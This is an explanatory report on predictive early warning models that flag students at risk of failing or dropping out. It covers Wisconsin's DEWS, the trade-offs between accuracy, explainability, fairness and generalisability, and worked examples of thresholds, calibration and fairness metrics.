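# Explainability, fairness and generalisability as competing criteria for predictive models used in student support

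## What student support models do and what is asked of them

Schools, colleges and universities use software called early warning systems to score students for their risk of failing or leaving, so that staff can decide whom to contact with advice, tutoring or money while help can still make a difference. The scores come from a predictive model, which analysts fit to the records of earlier students whose results are already known. Institutions want the model to be accurate, and they now also want it to be explainable, fair and generalisable. An explainable model lets staff understand why a student has a high score. A fair model does not serve one group of students worse than another. A generalisable model keeps working for students other than those whose records built it, such as next year's intake or the students of a different college. These demands can conflict, though researchers disagree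 about how often they do.

The best-known early system was Course Signals, which Purdue University in Indiana piloted in 2007, according to *Signals at Purdue*, published by EDUCAUSE, the US association for technology in higher education. It gave each student in a course a red, yellow or green light, which guided instructors when they wrote to students. In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, Purdue staff reported that the system had reached more than 25,000 students, and that Purdue had retained 87 per cent of those who took at least one Signals course against 69 per cent of the rest. Critics objected that students who stay longer have more chances to take a Signals course, so the gap is weak evidence that the system improved retention. The Open Academic Analytics Initiative, a grant project that ended in January 2013, followed. It built a model at Marist College in New York State, tried it at two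 community colleges and two historically Black institutions, and released it under an open licence, according to *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students* (Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, 2014). Predictive scoring is now common. In the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), conducted in the US that spring, 54 per cent of respondents said their institution uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 17 per cent said it uses none for student success. Only 130 people answered, 6 per cent of those invited, so the 54 per cent is a rough figure.

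### From a student's record to an adviser's list

The models use data the institution already holds, usually earlier grades and test scores, enrolment details such as programme and course load, activity in the learning platform (the website where students read course material and hand in work), and demographics. The Marist model used gender, age and school test scores, along with learning platform data on site visits, submitted assignments and marks earned so far. Staff at an Ontario college, interviewed for *This is not a data problem* (2024), said they load "everything we can find" into a commercial platform and let it determine which inputs matter.

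The inputs also depend on when the score is calculated. Before a student arrives, the Ontario college has only the application. Once the student has grades there, the grade average becomes the strongest input, and the college updates the score every semester. An early score leaves more time to help but is based on less evidence.

The analyst then trains the model on the inputs for past students and what happened to each of them. The computer predicts a result for each student, compares it with the real one and adjusts the weights on the inputs to reduce the errors. Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, describe this as supervised learning, because the known results "supervise" the fit.

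In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) imitated a commercial system using 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, with 46 inputs per student. They trained on about half the records, used a quarter to correct the probabilities, and kept the last quarter for testing. Success meant finishing the programme within the allowed period, which is the college's own administrative definition. Students who transferred to another institution therefore counted as failures, and a model trained on that label will treat them the same as students who flunked out.

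The trained model turns a current student's inputs into a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the student will not succeed, as the institution defines success. Someone then picks a threshold, and a student whose score passes it is flagged, meaning put on the list for help. Gillani and colleagues note that there is no standard answer to whether a school should step in at a 20, 51 or 90 per cent chance of dropping out. Institutions often choose the threshold to match their capacity, since an adviser with time for forty students needs one that about forty students pass. Some institutions set two thresholds and sort students into colours. Advisers at the Ontario college see red, yellow or green and cannot view the probability.

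In the last step, a person takes over from the model and contacts the student. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers could see a student's predicted risk level but the student could not. The risk flags prompted meetings, and after each one the advisers logged what they had done, choosing from twenty options such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to an instructor. The researchers estimate that about two in three of these interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked, such as money trouble or personal circumstances, which suggests that much of the choice of help came from the conversation.

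### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Most early warning systems run on standard methods. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) lists the usual ones as logistic regression, gradient boosting and random forests.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

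Here p is the risk score, the x's are the student's inputs, and the b's are the weights, or coefficients, that training sets. Suppose x₁ is the number of assignments a student missed in the first month and b₁ is 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, each missed assignment multiplies the odds of not succeeding by about 1.5, with the other inputs held fixed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The resulting change in percentage points depends on the student's starting risk. For a student at 20 per cent, the odds are 0.25, and one more missed assignment raises them to about 0.37, a risk of 27 per cent. The same missed assignment takes a student from 50 per cent to 60.

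People often use changes in probability as a convenient shorthand for logistic regression coefficients, although each coefficient corresponds to a constant multiplier of the odds. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025), for example, interprets its coefficient for the final school grade as a roughly 1 per cent higher probability of completing university per extra point, for one cluster of students. Coefficients also describe associations in past records, so they do not guarantee that following up a missing assignment will lower a student's risk.

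Many systems use a regularised version, which penalises large weights during training so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Elastic Net, one such version, sets many weights to exactly zero, so there are fewer to read.

Boosted trees combine many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (did the student log in during week one? is the grade average below 2.5?) that ends in a number. Boosting grows a small tree, grows another to correct its errors, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. The score comes from the sum of all the trees' outputs. XGBoost is the most common software for this. A random forest also combines many trees, but grows them independently and averages their outputs.

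A single small decision tree is easy to follow, but a model that combines several hundred is not, because the same input appears in many of the trees with different cut-offs, and its effect in each depends on other inputs. Such a model has no single weight for missed assignments, for example. However, it can pick up combinations of inputs that nobody specified in advance, which often makes it more accurate. In *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026) fitted Elastic Net, random forests and XGBoost to the platform logs of 389 students in three computer science courses at two German universities. The Elastic Net coefficients had a sign, so the researchers could see that work bunched around or after the deadline often went with lower predicted achievement. XGBoost ranked inputs by how strongly they separated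 students, but did not show whether more of an input meant higher or lower risk.

### Right flags and wrong ones

A flag is a positive result in the same sense as a positive medical test, meaning that the model has detected a possible problem. Some authors use the opposite convention. McConvey and colleagues, for example, treat predicted success as positive, so their "false positive" is a struggling student who is not flagged to an adviser.

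Each decision to flag or not can turn out in four ways. Take a college with 200 new students, of whom 50 will not succeed, and an adviser with forty places on the list:

| | Does not succeed | Succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 (rightly flagged) | 15 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 25 (missed students) | 135 (rightly left alone) | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of students who do not succeed, which is 50 of 200, or 25 per cent. The missed-student rate, or false negative rate, is the share of those 50 whom the model failed to flag, which is 25, or 50 per cent. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of the 150 successful students whom the model flagged, which is 15, or 10 per cent. Precision of flags is the share of flagged students who do not succeed, which is 25 of 40, or about 63 per cent.

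Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed students but increases false alarms. If the college hired a second adviser and flagged 80 students, the model might catch 38 of the 50 and raise 42 false alarms. The missed-student rate would fall to 24 per cent, the false-alarm rate would rise to 28 per cent, and fewer than half the flags would be correct.

Two further measures, calibration and AUC, assess the scores themselves and do not require a threshold. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual failure rates. If ten students each have a score of 30 per cent, the scores are calibrated at that level when three of them fail, and far too optimistic when six do. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen student who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who succeeds, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two students who fail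 scored 0.7 and 0.4, and three who succeed scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failing student has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

If all five scores are halved, the order and the AUC stay the same, but every probability changes, and a threshold of 40 per cent that used to flag three students would flag nobody. AUC therefore does not measure calibration. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, put the AUC of the best first-year dropout models at between 0.7 and 0.9. Schwerter and colleagues point out that most studies report only measures of this sort and rarely check calibration, which matters as soon as a college uses a particular score to decide who gets help.

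### Why a good ranking is not enough

Explainability matters because staff have to act on a model's flags. For applicants, the Ontario college's model relied most on a combination of the season in which a person applied, their age and their programme. These factors surprised the advising team, which had its own rules of thumb for spotting students in trouble. The team could not tell why the combination mattered, so they could not work out what help to offer. They did not feel able to dispute it either, and one director said, "So it's hard to argue with that." An adviser who can see what drove a score can notice that a grade is missing from the record, or that the student has already solved the problem. To let advisers see this, an institution can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, or it can add a post hoc explanation, in which a second method such as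 SHAP or LIME explains a complex model's score afterwards.

Fairness matters because a model can flag students who are doing well and miss students who are struggling, and these errors do different kinds of harm and can fall on different people. McConvey and colleagues illustrate this with two composite students. One is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. The model flags her largely because of her postal code, funding source and family background, although she is managing well. She takes up a scarce appointment and reads the flag as a judgment that she does not belong. The other is an international student struggling through coursework in his third language. Past international students completed at high rates, so the model rates him as low risk, and his adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. These examples reflect a pattern in the researchers'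 data, where domestic students and those of traditional age had the highest flag rates and international students had the highest predicted success. A model's overall accuracy can look acceptable even when errors like these are concentrated in one group.

Generalisability matters most to institutions that cannot build their own model. Gillani and colleagues describe a "cold start" problem in small school districts, which have too few past students to train a model and so borrow data from larger districts. Gardner and colleagues add that under-resourced universities often have the greatest need and increasingly adopt models from outside vendors that do not share the technical details. Using a model trained on one institution's records (the source) at another institution (the target) is called transfer. Even a university that trains its own model faces a mild form of the problem every autumn,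 because it applies the model to students who were not in the training data.

### Logical, empirical and practical conflicts

When somebody reports that two of these demands conflict, it pays to ask what sort of obstacle they met, because the remedies differ.

A conflict between two requirements is logical when no possible model could meet both. Fairness is the standard example. If groups have different base rates, a model that predicts imperfectly cannot be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates and equal flag rates across them. Better data or algorithms will not help, so the institution has to decide which requirement to relax or give up.

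An empirical conflict between two criteria is weaker than a mathematical one, because a new model might meet both even if no model tried so far has. Schwerter and colleagues found that random forests best fitted the course they were trained on, while Elastic Net performed better in the others. This result comes from three courses and 389 students, and no theorem implies that it holds generally. Gardner and colleagues found no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy across dozens of models at four US universities, although many people expect one. Whether an understandable model must predict worse is also an empirical question, and an institution can test it on its own records in an afternoon or two.

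In a practical conflict, a suitable model may exist, but limits of data, money, law or contract keep the institution from obtaining it. Vendor contracts generally bar a college from changing or retraining a model it has bought, so the college can only adjust the model's scores. Privacy rules kept the four universities in Gardner's study from pooling student records, so they exchanged only trained models. Missing data can even prevent a fairness test. McConvey and colleagues could not test fairness for first-generation students because the college had recorded that status for only 47 per cent of its intake.

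These kinds of limit can also combine. In the college of 200, fifty students will not succeed and the adviser has forty places, so even with a perfect model ten of them will go without a place. That shortfall follows arithmetically from the number of places, which is a budget decision.

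## Deciding what the risk score is for

Before a college can evaluate a model, it has to decide how many support places to offer, which outcome the model should predict, what help flagged students will receive, and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. These are not statistical questions, but the answers affect the results of the statistical tests.

Suppose a college admits 1,000 students a year and has 300 advising places. Its students belong to two groups, A and B. With no extra help, this is what would happen to them:

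| | Entrants | Will not complete | Will complete | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Group B | 400 | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 720 | 28% |

A perfect model would put all 280 non-completers on the list with 20 places left over, but a real model's list will include many students who would have completed anyway.

The figures in the table depend on how the college defines completion. Suppose 70 of the 280 students who did not complete transferred and graduated elsewhere, 50 from group A and 20 from group B. If the college stops counting them as failures, the base rate falls to about 12 per cent in group A and 35 per cent in group B. Group B's rate goes from twice group A's to three times, although no student has done anything differently. The error rates change too, because any flags on the transferring students become false alarms. If another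 college adopts the model but defines completion differently, a poor result there may come from the definition rather than the students.

Which of two models is better can depend on the number of support places. Suppose one model finds 75 non-completers in its first 100 flags and 140 in its first 300, while another finds 60 and 150. The first model is better for a college with 100 places, and the second is better for a college with 300. AUC summarises the ranking of all students, so it is not enough to choose between them.

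The costs of the errors determine where the threshold should go. Let M be the cost of missing a student who goes on to fail, and F the cost of contacting one who would have been fine. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving the student alone, p × M, is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, that is

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a student who needs help is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed student. That is implausible if the help is a friendly email and more plausible if it is a compulsory remedial course, so the college can't weigh the two errors until it knows what help it will offer. The formula also assumes that the scores are calibrated and that there are enough places. If 450 students at the invented college score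 above 20 per cent and there are only 300 places, 150 students will go without help they should get by the college's own weighting.

### One label for several kinds of leaving

Most systems predict a single yes-or-no outcome, which often combines largely unrelated results. The Ontario college's label, for example, grouped transfers with failures. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, Wisconsin's school system grouped dropouts with students who took longer than four years to finish high school, so a student who needed one extra term had the same label as one who never came back.

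At a college, the same label can cover a student who moves to a university nearer home, one who can't pay the rent and one who is failing calculus. The first needs help transferring credits or nothing at all, the second needs a grant and the third needs a tutor. The model combines the three risks into one score, so an adviser who sees 40 per cent can't tell which risk is large. Explaining the score afterwards doesn't help much either. If part-time enrolment raises it, that could be because part-time students are short of money or because they are more likely to transfer. Most of a model's accuracy might even come from predicting transfers, and an advising appointment has little to offer students who are transferring.

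A college can train a separate model for each outcome, but it then has fewer examples of each, and many colleges record only that a student did not return. Two simpler options are to remove known transfers from the label and to predict something closer to the help on offer. A college that offers tutoring, for example, could predict whether a student will fail a particular course this term.

### Risk, need and benefit

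Even if the outcome label is accurate, a student's risk of leaving is different from their need for help. A student whose parent is dying may need a lot of help and still be almost certain to graduate.

The benefit of help is the student's chance of success with it minus the chance without it, and a college cannot work this out from the student's risk or need. Suppose a meeting would cut one student's risk of leaving from 90 to 88 per cent and another's from 45 to 30 per cent. Ranking by risk puts the first student on top, although the second would gain more than seven times as much.

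*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment that sent more than 53,000 college students reminders to renew their financial aid applications before a deadline. In one year, reminding everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37 per cent. When only some students could be reminded, choosing those least likely to renew was detrimental, and choosing those with middling chances worked best. The researchers estimated that applying their preferred rule to half the students would secure about three quarters of the gain from reminding all of them. One plausible reason is that reminders work on people who forgot, and the students least likely to file had not simply forgotten.

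Benefit is harder to predict than risk because nobody ever observes the same student both with and without help. It has to be estimated by comparing groups, ideally in an experiment, and the estimates are much noisier than risk scores. The researchers therefore combined the two approaches, using the accurate risk predictions to rank students and the experiment to choose which range of risk to target. Their result is for a reminder, and intensive tutoring could easily have a different pattern, with the largest gains among students at high risk.

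A college may also decide that its worst-off students should get help first, even if others would gain more. This is a defensible value judgment, but a college that sorts students by risk makes it without saying so.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

The most thoroughly studied system of this kind is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), launched statewide in 2012. About 90 per cent of the state's high school students graduate on time, but the gap between groups is among the widest in the country. In 2019–20 the rate was over 94 per cent for White students and 75 per cent for Black students. Around 6,000 students drop out each year, mostly in the last two grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department wanted to identify these students in the middle grades, when the signs first appear.

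*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the department used more than 40 inputs to score public school students in grades 5 to 8. These included attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, family income, race, and the make-up of the student's year group. The models combined methods such as random forests and boosted trees. Every year the department trained new models for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew.

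The published score was the chance of graduating on time, so a low score meant high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the cut-off as 78.5 out of 100. Students were labelled high risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11 per cent of students were high risk and 6 per cent moderate. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended, but did not require, that they start with the high-risk group.

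Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk students did, as did 83 per cent of the moderate group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, so the system ranked students fairly well, but the precision of the high-risk label was only around 30 per cent. Some of the high-risk students who graduated on time may have done so because the label got them help.

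The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, more so for White students than for non-White students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, White students scored about 35 and non-White students about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

The Markup (2023), a news outlet that investigates how institutions use technology, reported that the system raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic students more often than about White ones. This can be true even though Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students with the same actual chance of graduating, the model overstated the risk of White students by more. A false-alarm rate covers everyone who graduates, and most White graduates had scores far above the cut-off, so few of them were flagged.

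In its description of the system, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said that it used demographic attributes to compare each student with the most similar students possible, and that schools should treat the score as "a starting point for inquiry". In October 2023 it withdrew the scores, telling districts in a letter that it was pausing its early warning systems to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve". The letter did not mention race or false alarms.

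### Did the labels raise graduation?

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped students. Students just above and below a cut-off are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the high-risk label. If the label leads schools to help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off.

Researchers compared 1,888 students within one point of the threshold between moderate and high risk, in districts that used the system. The high-risk label was associated with a graduation rate about 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points when the researchers halved the width of the window and 2.4 when they doubled it, and both intervals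 still included zero. So the labels may have helped a fair amount or not at all. The method also doesn't estimate the effect on students far from the thresholds, including those at greatest risk.

A five-point gain would be large for a coloured label on a website. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to give useful help to students labelled high-risk.

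### Scoring schools or scoring students

The same researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two boosted-tree models on about 160,000 students and tested both on 40,000 others. The first model used all the available data, while the second used only information about the student's surroundings, such as the size and average test scores of the year group, the district's spending and local incomes. The second model gave near-identical scores to students in the same school.

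Perdomo and colleagues then listed the riskiest 11 per cent of students according to each model. On the full model's list, 61 per cent of students graduated on time, against 68 per cent on the surroundings model's list. They argue that this difference doesn't matter. If help adds five percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, it can do so for anyone whose chance is well below 95 per cent, which includes the students on both lists. Helping the students on either list would therefore produce the same number of extra graduates, and the surroundings model's list is simpler, cheaper and easier to justify. Perdomo told The Markup that it is also "much more actionable", since a state can reduce class sizes in a school but not for a single student.

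The argument depends on help adding the same five points for everyone. Out of every 1,000 students flagged, the full model finds 390 who will not graduate and the surroundings model finds 320. If help instead enables one in eight of those students to graduate, using individual scores yields about 49 extra graduates, compared with 40 for the surroundings model. But the school-based list could also yield more, because its students had better attendance and test scores. They were closer to graduating and might respond more to help, as students in the middle did in the financial aid experiment.

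Targeting schools also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. About 10 per cent of the test group had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating according to the full model but were not flagged by the surroundings model.

Wisconsin's results come from heavy segregation between districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying them to somewhere like New York City. They transfer even less directly to a college deciding which of its own entrants to help, because those students all attend the same institution. The nearest equivalent would be directing help to whole courses or programmes with high failure rates. This is worth trying, but the Wisconsin study did not test it.

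### Better predictions or more places

A college with money to spend on student support could improve its model or hire another adviser. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) shows when each is the better use of the money.

Their model has an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population but can see only a share α of that population. The value of the system is the proportion of the worst-off whom the agency sees, or one minus the missed-student rate. They measure prediction quality by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Their prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in α divided by the gain from an equal increase in R². If it is above 1, seeing slightly more people helps more than slightly improving the predictions.

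For the mathematics they assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution and that the errors are independent of the predictions. The value is then

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on the normal curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation √R² both fall below their cut-offs.

The invented college has β = 0.28 and α = 0.30. Suppose it ranks students by how far its model predicts they will get in their programme, and the model has an R² of 0.2, which is typical of such systems. Under the formula, its 300 places would reach about 141 of the 280 non-completers. Raising R² to 0.3 would increase that to about 156, while adding 100 places and keeping the old model would increase it to about 174. The extra places would reach roughly twice as many additional non-completers as the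 better model, so the college should buy them unless they cost more than about twice as much. They might, because an adviser's salary recurs every year. But a college that already uses its best data may not be able to raise R² by that much at any price.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1 over a wide range, for instance whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3 and 50 per cent of the population, and there are no more places than people in that group. The exceptions are at the two extremes of accuracy, so they call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". When predictions are close to useless, a small improvement helps a lot, because the agency is otherwise choosing almost at random. When predictions are nearly perfect and there are just as many places as people who need them, further improvements matter again.

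They also tested this on German unemployment records, where none of the assumptions holds exactly. A boosted-tree model with an R² of 0.15 found 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed when the agency could see 10 per cent of jobseekers, and 56 per cent when it could see 25 per cent. A decision tree four questions deep, which fits on one sheet of paper, found 1 to 8 per cent fewer than the boosted trees. The agency could make up that loss by seeing somewhat more people, so it can measure the loss from using an interpretable model in extra adviser hours.

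The analysis assumes that false alarms are harmless, but a student who reads a flag as a verdict could be harmed by one. It also measures how many people are identified rather than how many are helped.

### Do flagged students do better?

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence on whether early warning systems help students, but there are few of them. Perdomo and colleagues summarise a US trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which half the schools adopted such a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

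Results at universities look better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by 7 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the trial tested the whole programme and cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* describes another trial, in which a university contacted a random selection of students with a predicted 31 to 40 per cent chance of completing. The contacted students were more likely to stay than those not contacted.

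How staff use the scores probably explains some of the difference. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, found that students scored by Montana's voluntary state system were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than others at the same school. They do not claim that the scores caused this, since schools chose whether to take part and sometimes which students to score. In their survey, 39 per cent of participating schools used no data at all when deciding how to intervene, so the scores did not inform those decisions. Only about 35 people answered, so the figure is rough.

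The most detailed recent evidence on outreach comes from *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, a December 2025 evaluation at Massey University in New Zealand. Each day, a model there updates its estimate of each student's chance of completing, and a central team uses the estimates to decide whom to email, phone or text. The evaluation covers 1,859 students who received this support between 2022 and 2024, most of them once.

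Because support was not assigned at random, the researchers built a comparison group by matching each supported student with up to two unsupported students in the same programme and study mode. The matched students had similar backgrounds and, above all, a similar risk score in the month before the contact. The score depends on recent activity in the learning platform, so matching on it also excluded most students who had quietly quit before the contact. Including them in the comparison group would have made the support look more effective than it was. The researchers then applied a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of who gets support with a model of how students do. The estimate is right if either model is right, as long as no unmeasured factor affects both support and outcomes.

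| Outcome at the end of the support year | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Courses failed that year | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| Courses passed that year | +0.61 | −0.45 to 1.60 |
| Average grade to date (points) | +8.8 | 2.7 to 14.0 |
| Courses failed to date | −3.60 | −5.31 to −1.92 |
| Share of qualification completed (points) | +7.9 | −1.4 to 17.6 |

The drop in failed courses is encouraging, but the evidence on progress towards the degree is inconclusive. A sensitivity test found that the result for courses failed that year would still hold if a hidden factor multiplied a student's odds of getting support by up to 2.5.

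However, the table shows that supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses in the year of the support but 3.6 fewer over their whole enrolment up to that point. Only 78 of the 1,859 had support in more than one year, so the support can't account for most of the larger gap. The most likely explanation is that supported students had already failed fewer courses before anybody contacted them. If so, the matching left the groups unequal, and the estimates for the support year may be too high as well.

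The design also cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the phone call. It compares students who got support with students who did not, and does not show how well the same team would have done with a simple rule, such as calling everyone who failed a course last term. A college needs that comparison to decide whether to pay for a model. Liu and colleagues, borrowing a term from other researchers, call the simple-rule alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual".

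### When help changes the data

If the help does work, it distorts the records available for the next model. Suppose 100 entrants at the invented college miss several early assignments, and 60 of them would not complete without help. The model gives them a risk of 60 per cent, the college flags all 100, and advisers help 20 of the 60 to complete. The records now show 40 non-completers, so the flags appear to have a precision of 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of the flagged students would not have completed without help. The measured precision falls further as advisers help more students to complete.

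When the college retrains on those records, students with the same pattern get a risk score of 40 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent threshold, so the college no longer flags them. Nobody calls them, and 60 of the next 100 fail. After the next retraining, the model flags students like them again.

Wisconsin's risk scores could have influenced the data used to train its later models. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and schools had been able to see scores since 2013–14. Perdomo and colleagues tested for this influence by training a model with the old scores and labels as extra inputs. If the scores had changed what happened to students, adding them should have improved the predictions. The AUC was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without, which fits the weak effect on graduation. This is not a strong test,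 though, because inputs the model already had almost entirely determined the old scores.

A college can reduce the problem by recording who got which help and when, so that it can at least see which results the help may have changed. Training the model only on students who got no help is not a full solution, because advisers did not choose at random whom to help.

Allocating some places by lottery is the cleanest fix, and a shortage of places makes it easier to justify. The students ranked 250th and 350th at the invented college probably differ very little, so the college could allocate the last 50 places by lottery among the 100 students around the cut-off. The outcomes of the 50 who miss out would show what happens without help. One year's lottery would not show whether the help works, since detecting a rise in completion from 70 to 75 per cent requires about 1,250 students in each group,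 or 25 years of lotteries. Several colleges could pool their results, or a single college could measure an outcome that shows up sooner and varies more, such as the number of courses failed that term.

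## Measuring fairness between groups of students

Once a college has decided what to predict and how many students it can help, it can check whether the model serves different groups of students equally well. Group fairness requires some measure of the model's behaviour to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

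Most fairness measures come from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where someone labelled high-risk can be denied a loan, a job or their freedom. In student support, the label leads to an offer of help. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, point out that a prediction that a student will drop out is neither good nor bad until somebody acts on it. Lenders usually wrong people through false alarms, by turning away reliable borrowers, whereas an early warning system does most harm by failing to flag struggling students. A college that copies its fairness test from lending may therefore protect students who are wrongly flagged rather than those who are missed.

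### Five ways to compare groups

A model has equal flag rates when it flags the same share of every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that this suits hiring and admissions, where an employer or university may want or be legally required to select the same share of each group. In student support, it gives each group the same number of places per head, regardless of how many of its members are struggling. Gardner and colleagues object that women drop out of some online data science courses more often than men, and a model with equal flag rates could not reflect that. The measure makes more sense when a college distrusts its records of who succeeded, or when every student could use the help.

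A model has equal error rates when its missed-student rate and its false-alarm rate are each the same for every group. An equal missed-student rate gives students who are going to fail the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group. The false-alarm rate matters to students who would have been fine, especially when a flag burdens them, for example with a term in a compulsory remedial course. Some researchers require only one of the two rates to be equal and call this equal opportunity. Because researchers differ over which prediction counts as "positive", one paper can use the name for equal missed-student rates and another for equal false-alarm rates.

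Equal precision means that flags are right equally often in every group. It mostly protects the advisers' time. If flags on mature students are usually wrong, advisers will learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

Calibration within groups means that the scores match actual failure rates in each group. It matters most when support places are limited. If the model understates the risk of one group, students in that group can fall below the cut-off while lower-risk students from other groups get places.

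Calibration resembles equal precision but does not guarantee it. Suppose every flagged evening student has a score of 60 per cent, while half the flagged day students have 60 per cent and half have 80 per cent. If the scores are calibrated, 60 per cent of the flags on evening students are correct, compared with 70 per cent of those on day students.

A college can also calculate the AUC separately for each group to see whether the model ranks students equally well within each one. This needs no threshold, but AUC does not measure calibration, so it would not show whether the model understates the risk of a whole group.

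A plain difference in AUC can also hide problems. The AUC is the area under a curve, called the ROC curve, which plots the share of failing students the model catches against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The curves of two groups can cross, so that the model works better for one group when the list is short and better for the other when it is long. In the subtraction, these differences cancel out. Gardner and colleagues therefore proposed ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), which adds up the gap between the curves and ignores which one is higher:

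ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here t is the false-alarm rate. If group A's curve is on average 0.06 higher than group B's over the left half of the plot and 0.06 lower over the right half, the two groups have the same AUC but the ABROCA is 0.06.

They compared five dropout models on men and women in 44 online courses. A classification tree had the highest average AUC, 0.715. Its ABROCA was 0.028, compared with 0.035 for a neural network with an AUC of 0.653, so the more accurate of the two also had the smaller gap between men and women. However, the lowest ABROCA, 0.018, came from a model with an AUC of only 0.558, which is barely better than guessing. A model that ranks students almost at random will perform about equally badly for both groups, so a low ABROCA is hard to interpret without the AUC.

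### Why the measures conflict

At the invented college, 120 of the 600 students in group A will not complete, and 160 of the 400 in group B. Suppose its model has a missed-student rate of 25 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 12.5 per cent in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 90 | 120 |
| False alarms | 60 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Missed students | 30 | 40 |
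| Missed-student rate | 25% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Precision of flags | 60% | 80% |
| Flag rate | 25% | 37.5% |

The error rates are equal and the college uses all 300 places, but the model flags students in group B one and a half times as often as those in group A. In group B, 80 per cent of flagged students and 16 per cent of unflagged students will not complete, compared with 60 per cent and 7 per cent in group A.

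A simple identity explains this. Both sides below are the share of a group that the model rightly flags:

flag rate × precision = base rate × (1 − missed-student rate)

The model correctly flags 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.20 × 0.75, or 15 per cent, of the students in group A and 30 per cent of those in group B. When base rates differ, any two of the flag rate, the precision and the missed-student rate can be equal across the groups, but not all three.

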